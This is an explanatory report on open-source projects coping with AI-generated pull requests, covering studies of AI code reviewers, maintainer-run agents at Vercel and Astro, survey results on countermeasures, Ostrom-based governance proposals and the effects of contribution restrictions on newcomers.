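AI reviewers can comment on things that tests don't cover, but there is little evidence that they can replace human reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) examines reviewed pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that had comments only from AI reviewers and 68.4% of the 1,176 that had comments only from people. The AI reviewers may not have caused this difference, because maintainers may not comment on pull requests they would reject anyway, leaving those with only AI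 comments.

The researchers also searched the AI reviewers' comments for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws. In 60% of the 98 unmerged pull requests that only AI had reviewed, comments with such words made up less than about a third of the total. The researchers call the rest noise and conclude that it contributed to the refusals, but they didn't run the same check on merged pull requests, and a keyword search can miss useful comments. A larger study they cite gives better evidence of noise. It found that developers acted on 60% of people's review comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI reviewers, depending on the tool, though newer tools may do better.

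*AI Slop and the Software Commons* recommends AI for jobs whose results a person can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports or comparing a contributor's claims with the tests. It advises against letting a tool close anything by itself until the project has measured how often the tool is wrong. A contributor can run the AI reviewer that the project uses before submitting and fix whatever it flags. This improves the patch if the flags are good, but if they aren't, the tool will approve a patch that still has the same problems.

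### Maintainers' own agents

Some maintainers would rather use their own agents than review the work of other people's agents. The cloud company Vercel develops AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on AI models, which is downloaded over 20 million times a week (Grammel and Dodds, 2026, *Building a software factory for AI SDK*). By late June 2026, AI SDK had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). Vercel set up several agents, including one to reproduce a reported bug, another to write a fix and another to review it. A person then decides whether to merge the result.

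Four weeks later, Vercel reported that its agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70–80% of issues. Closing an issue doesn't always mean solving the problem, and neither figure measures how much time the maintainers saved. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, says the team learns to trust an agent that has fixed instructions and a record of fixing a certain kind of bug. It can't build the same trust in a stranger's agent, whose instructions it has never seen.

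When maintainers run an agent themselves, the same person or team pays for the model and reviews the results, so they have every reason to stop running it when the work isn't worth reading.

The web framework Astro also uses agents to reproduce bugs and suggest fixes. The project asks the person who reported the bug to try the fix before a maintainer looks at it, so someone who wants the bug fixed does some of the checking. Fred Schott, who created Astro, says its maintainers now have control of a backlog that had troubled them for five years. His newer project, Flue, closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion.

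Vercel can pay for all this more easily than an unpaid maintainer can. Treude and Baltes describe the developer Pedro Piñera's proposal that a project's supporters pay to run instructions that contributors would submit in place of code. Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, proposed that maintainers improve such instructions and generate the code themselves. Under either proposal, an outsider could contribute an idea without sending a patch, but neither included an example of a project doing this.

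### What practitioners say they would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and identified 11 measures that projects used or were considering. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they would be to adopt each one. The researchers used the interviews to estimate how much effort each measure takes.

| Measure | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
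| Stricter automated tests | Low | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs | Low | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking about plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
| Flagging risky submissions, for example by account age | Medium | 58% |
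| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's plan before the code | High | 43% |
| Requiring verified identity or endorsement | High | 39% |
| Sharing triage among more people | High | 34% |

Each of the measures that take a lot of effort had support from fewer than half of the respondents, while more than half said they would probably adopt each of the others. The least popular was wider triage, which means asking more people to help sort incoming work, and projects short of reviewers may have nobody to ask. Respondents were predicting what they would do, so the table doesn't show how many projects already use these measures or whether they work.

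### Reviewers' time as a commons

The measures that are easiest for one project to adopt may do little for open source as a whole. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude look to the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom for a way out of the tragedy of the commons. Ostrom found that many communities had avoided the tragedy by making and enforcing their own rules, without dividing up the shared resource or waiting for a government to step in. She identified eight principles behind their success, and the paper turns each into a proposal for software projects.

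| Ostrom's principle | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Say what evidence a submission needs before anyone will review it |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Ask for more evidence when a change is risky or reviewers are short of time |
| Collective choice | Let contributors and reviewers agree on the rules together |
| Monitoring | Show reviewers the evidence next to the code |
| Graduated sanctions | Return incomplete work first, and restrict people who keep breaking the rules |
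| Conflict resolution | Let contributors appeal to a named maintainer |
| The right to organise | Have platforms and companies support the projects' own rules |
| Nested governance | Take up causes outside the project with tool developers, employers and teachers |

Under these proposals, a contributor would state on a form which AI tools they used, which parts they checked themselves and how they tested the change. The same requirements would apply to work done without AI, so hiding the use of AI would bring no advantage. A reviewer with doubts could ask for a walkthrough, in which the contributor explains the code and how the tests show that it works. Walkthroughs take time on both sides, so reviewers would normally ask for them only from first-time contributors and people whose earlier work had problems.

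Many of the communities Ostrom studied were groups of neighbours who expected to deal with one another for years, so a fisher who broke the rules would still have to face the rest of the village. Someone who sends one patch from a new account has much less to lose, and most of the accounts behind Click's flagged pull requests sent only one. Gradual penalties therefore seem better suited to regular contributors than to strangers. This may be why many projects have gone straight to closing pull requests and banning people.

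The case for action outside individual projects is stronger, because a project can close a bad pull request but can't stop its sender from trying the next project or persuade an employer to ignore contribution graphs. The paper suggests that software foundations collect data from many projects on review time, rework and faults found after merging. Such data would show whether a rule had reduced the total burden or only moved it to other projects.

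### The effect on honest newcomers

Rules about who may contribute can keep out people a project will need later. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined AI policies from two collections covering 209 projects and found that projects were trying both to protect maintainers' attention and to preserve ways for newcomers to learn. These aims conflict when ignoring newcomers is the quickest way to protect that attention.

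Afroz and colleagues call the danger a "rigidity trap". Closing a newcomer's patch saves time today, but the loss of a future maintainer may go unnoticed for years. Until then, the project looks healthy and its maintainers have no obvious reason to relax the rules. Filters that catch careless submissions may also catch the rough first attempts that "good first issue" labels were meant to encourage.

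It can be hard to decide who counts as a new contributor. The note-taking project Joplin announced in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* that it would close such pull requests without review because its maintainers lacked time. Somebody who had contributed for a year then had to ask whether they could continue.

Ruiz and Kling both know that a first patch can lead to further contributions. When Ruiz first tried to add arrowheads to the drawing program Excalidraw, the maintainers closed his pull request because he hadn't opened an issue first. He stayed to discuss the design, and they eventually merged a new version. Kling writes that many of Ladybird's maintainers started by sending patches to projects they cared about.

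They answer that outsiders can still contribute in other ways. Ladybird wants clear bug reports, website testing and design discussion, and Ruiz values the same sort of help. He thinks the discussion about arrowheads would still matter today, and that only the final coding has become easy. This is a good argument about what a project needs from outsiders, but it is less clear how people who never work on the project's code would become maintainers, who have to judge and repair it. Kling's announcement did not explain this.

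Leaving pull requests unrestricted wouldn't necessarily help beginners, because a careful first patch can wait weeks behind hundreds of careless ones, and tired maintainers may have little patience left when they reach it. A limit of three open pull requests hardly affects a beginner with one patch to offer, but requiring an earlier merge or someone to vouch for them affects them much more.

Afroz and colleagues propose asking newcomers for proof of engagement, such as an explanation of why a change is needed and which other solutions they considered. Someone who has worked on the problem should be able to provide this easily, whatever their record. An agent can also write a plausible explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly agents will learn to pass such checks. They expect it to be harder to fake an understanding of the project through a whole discussion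 and several revisions, but a maintainer has to take part in that discussion to judge whether the understanding is real.

Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether bans and restrictions on new contributors are sustainable for a project in the long run. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that restricted pull requests with similar projects that didn't, to see whether newcomers find other ways to get involved. They will have to work out the dates of the restrictions from announcements and old policy files, because GitHub's public data shows only a project's current settings.
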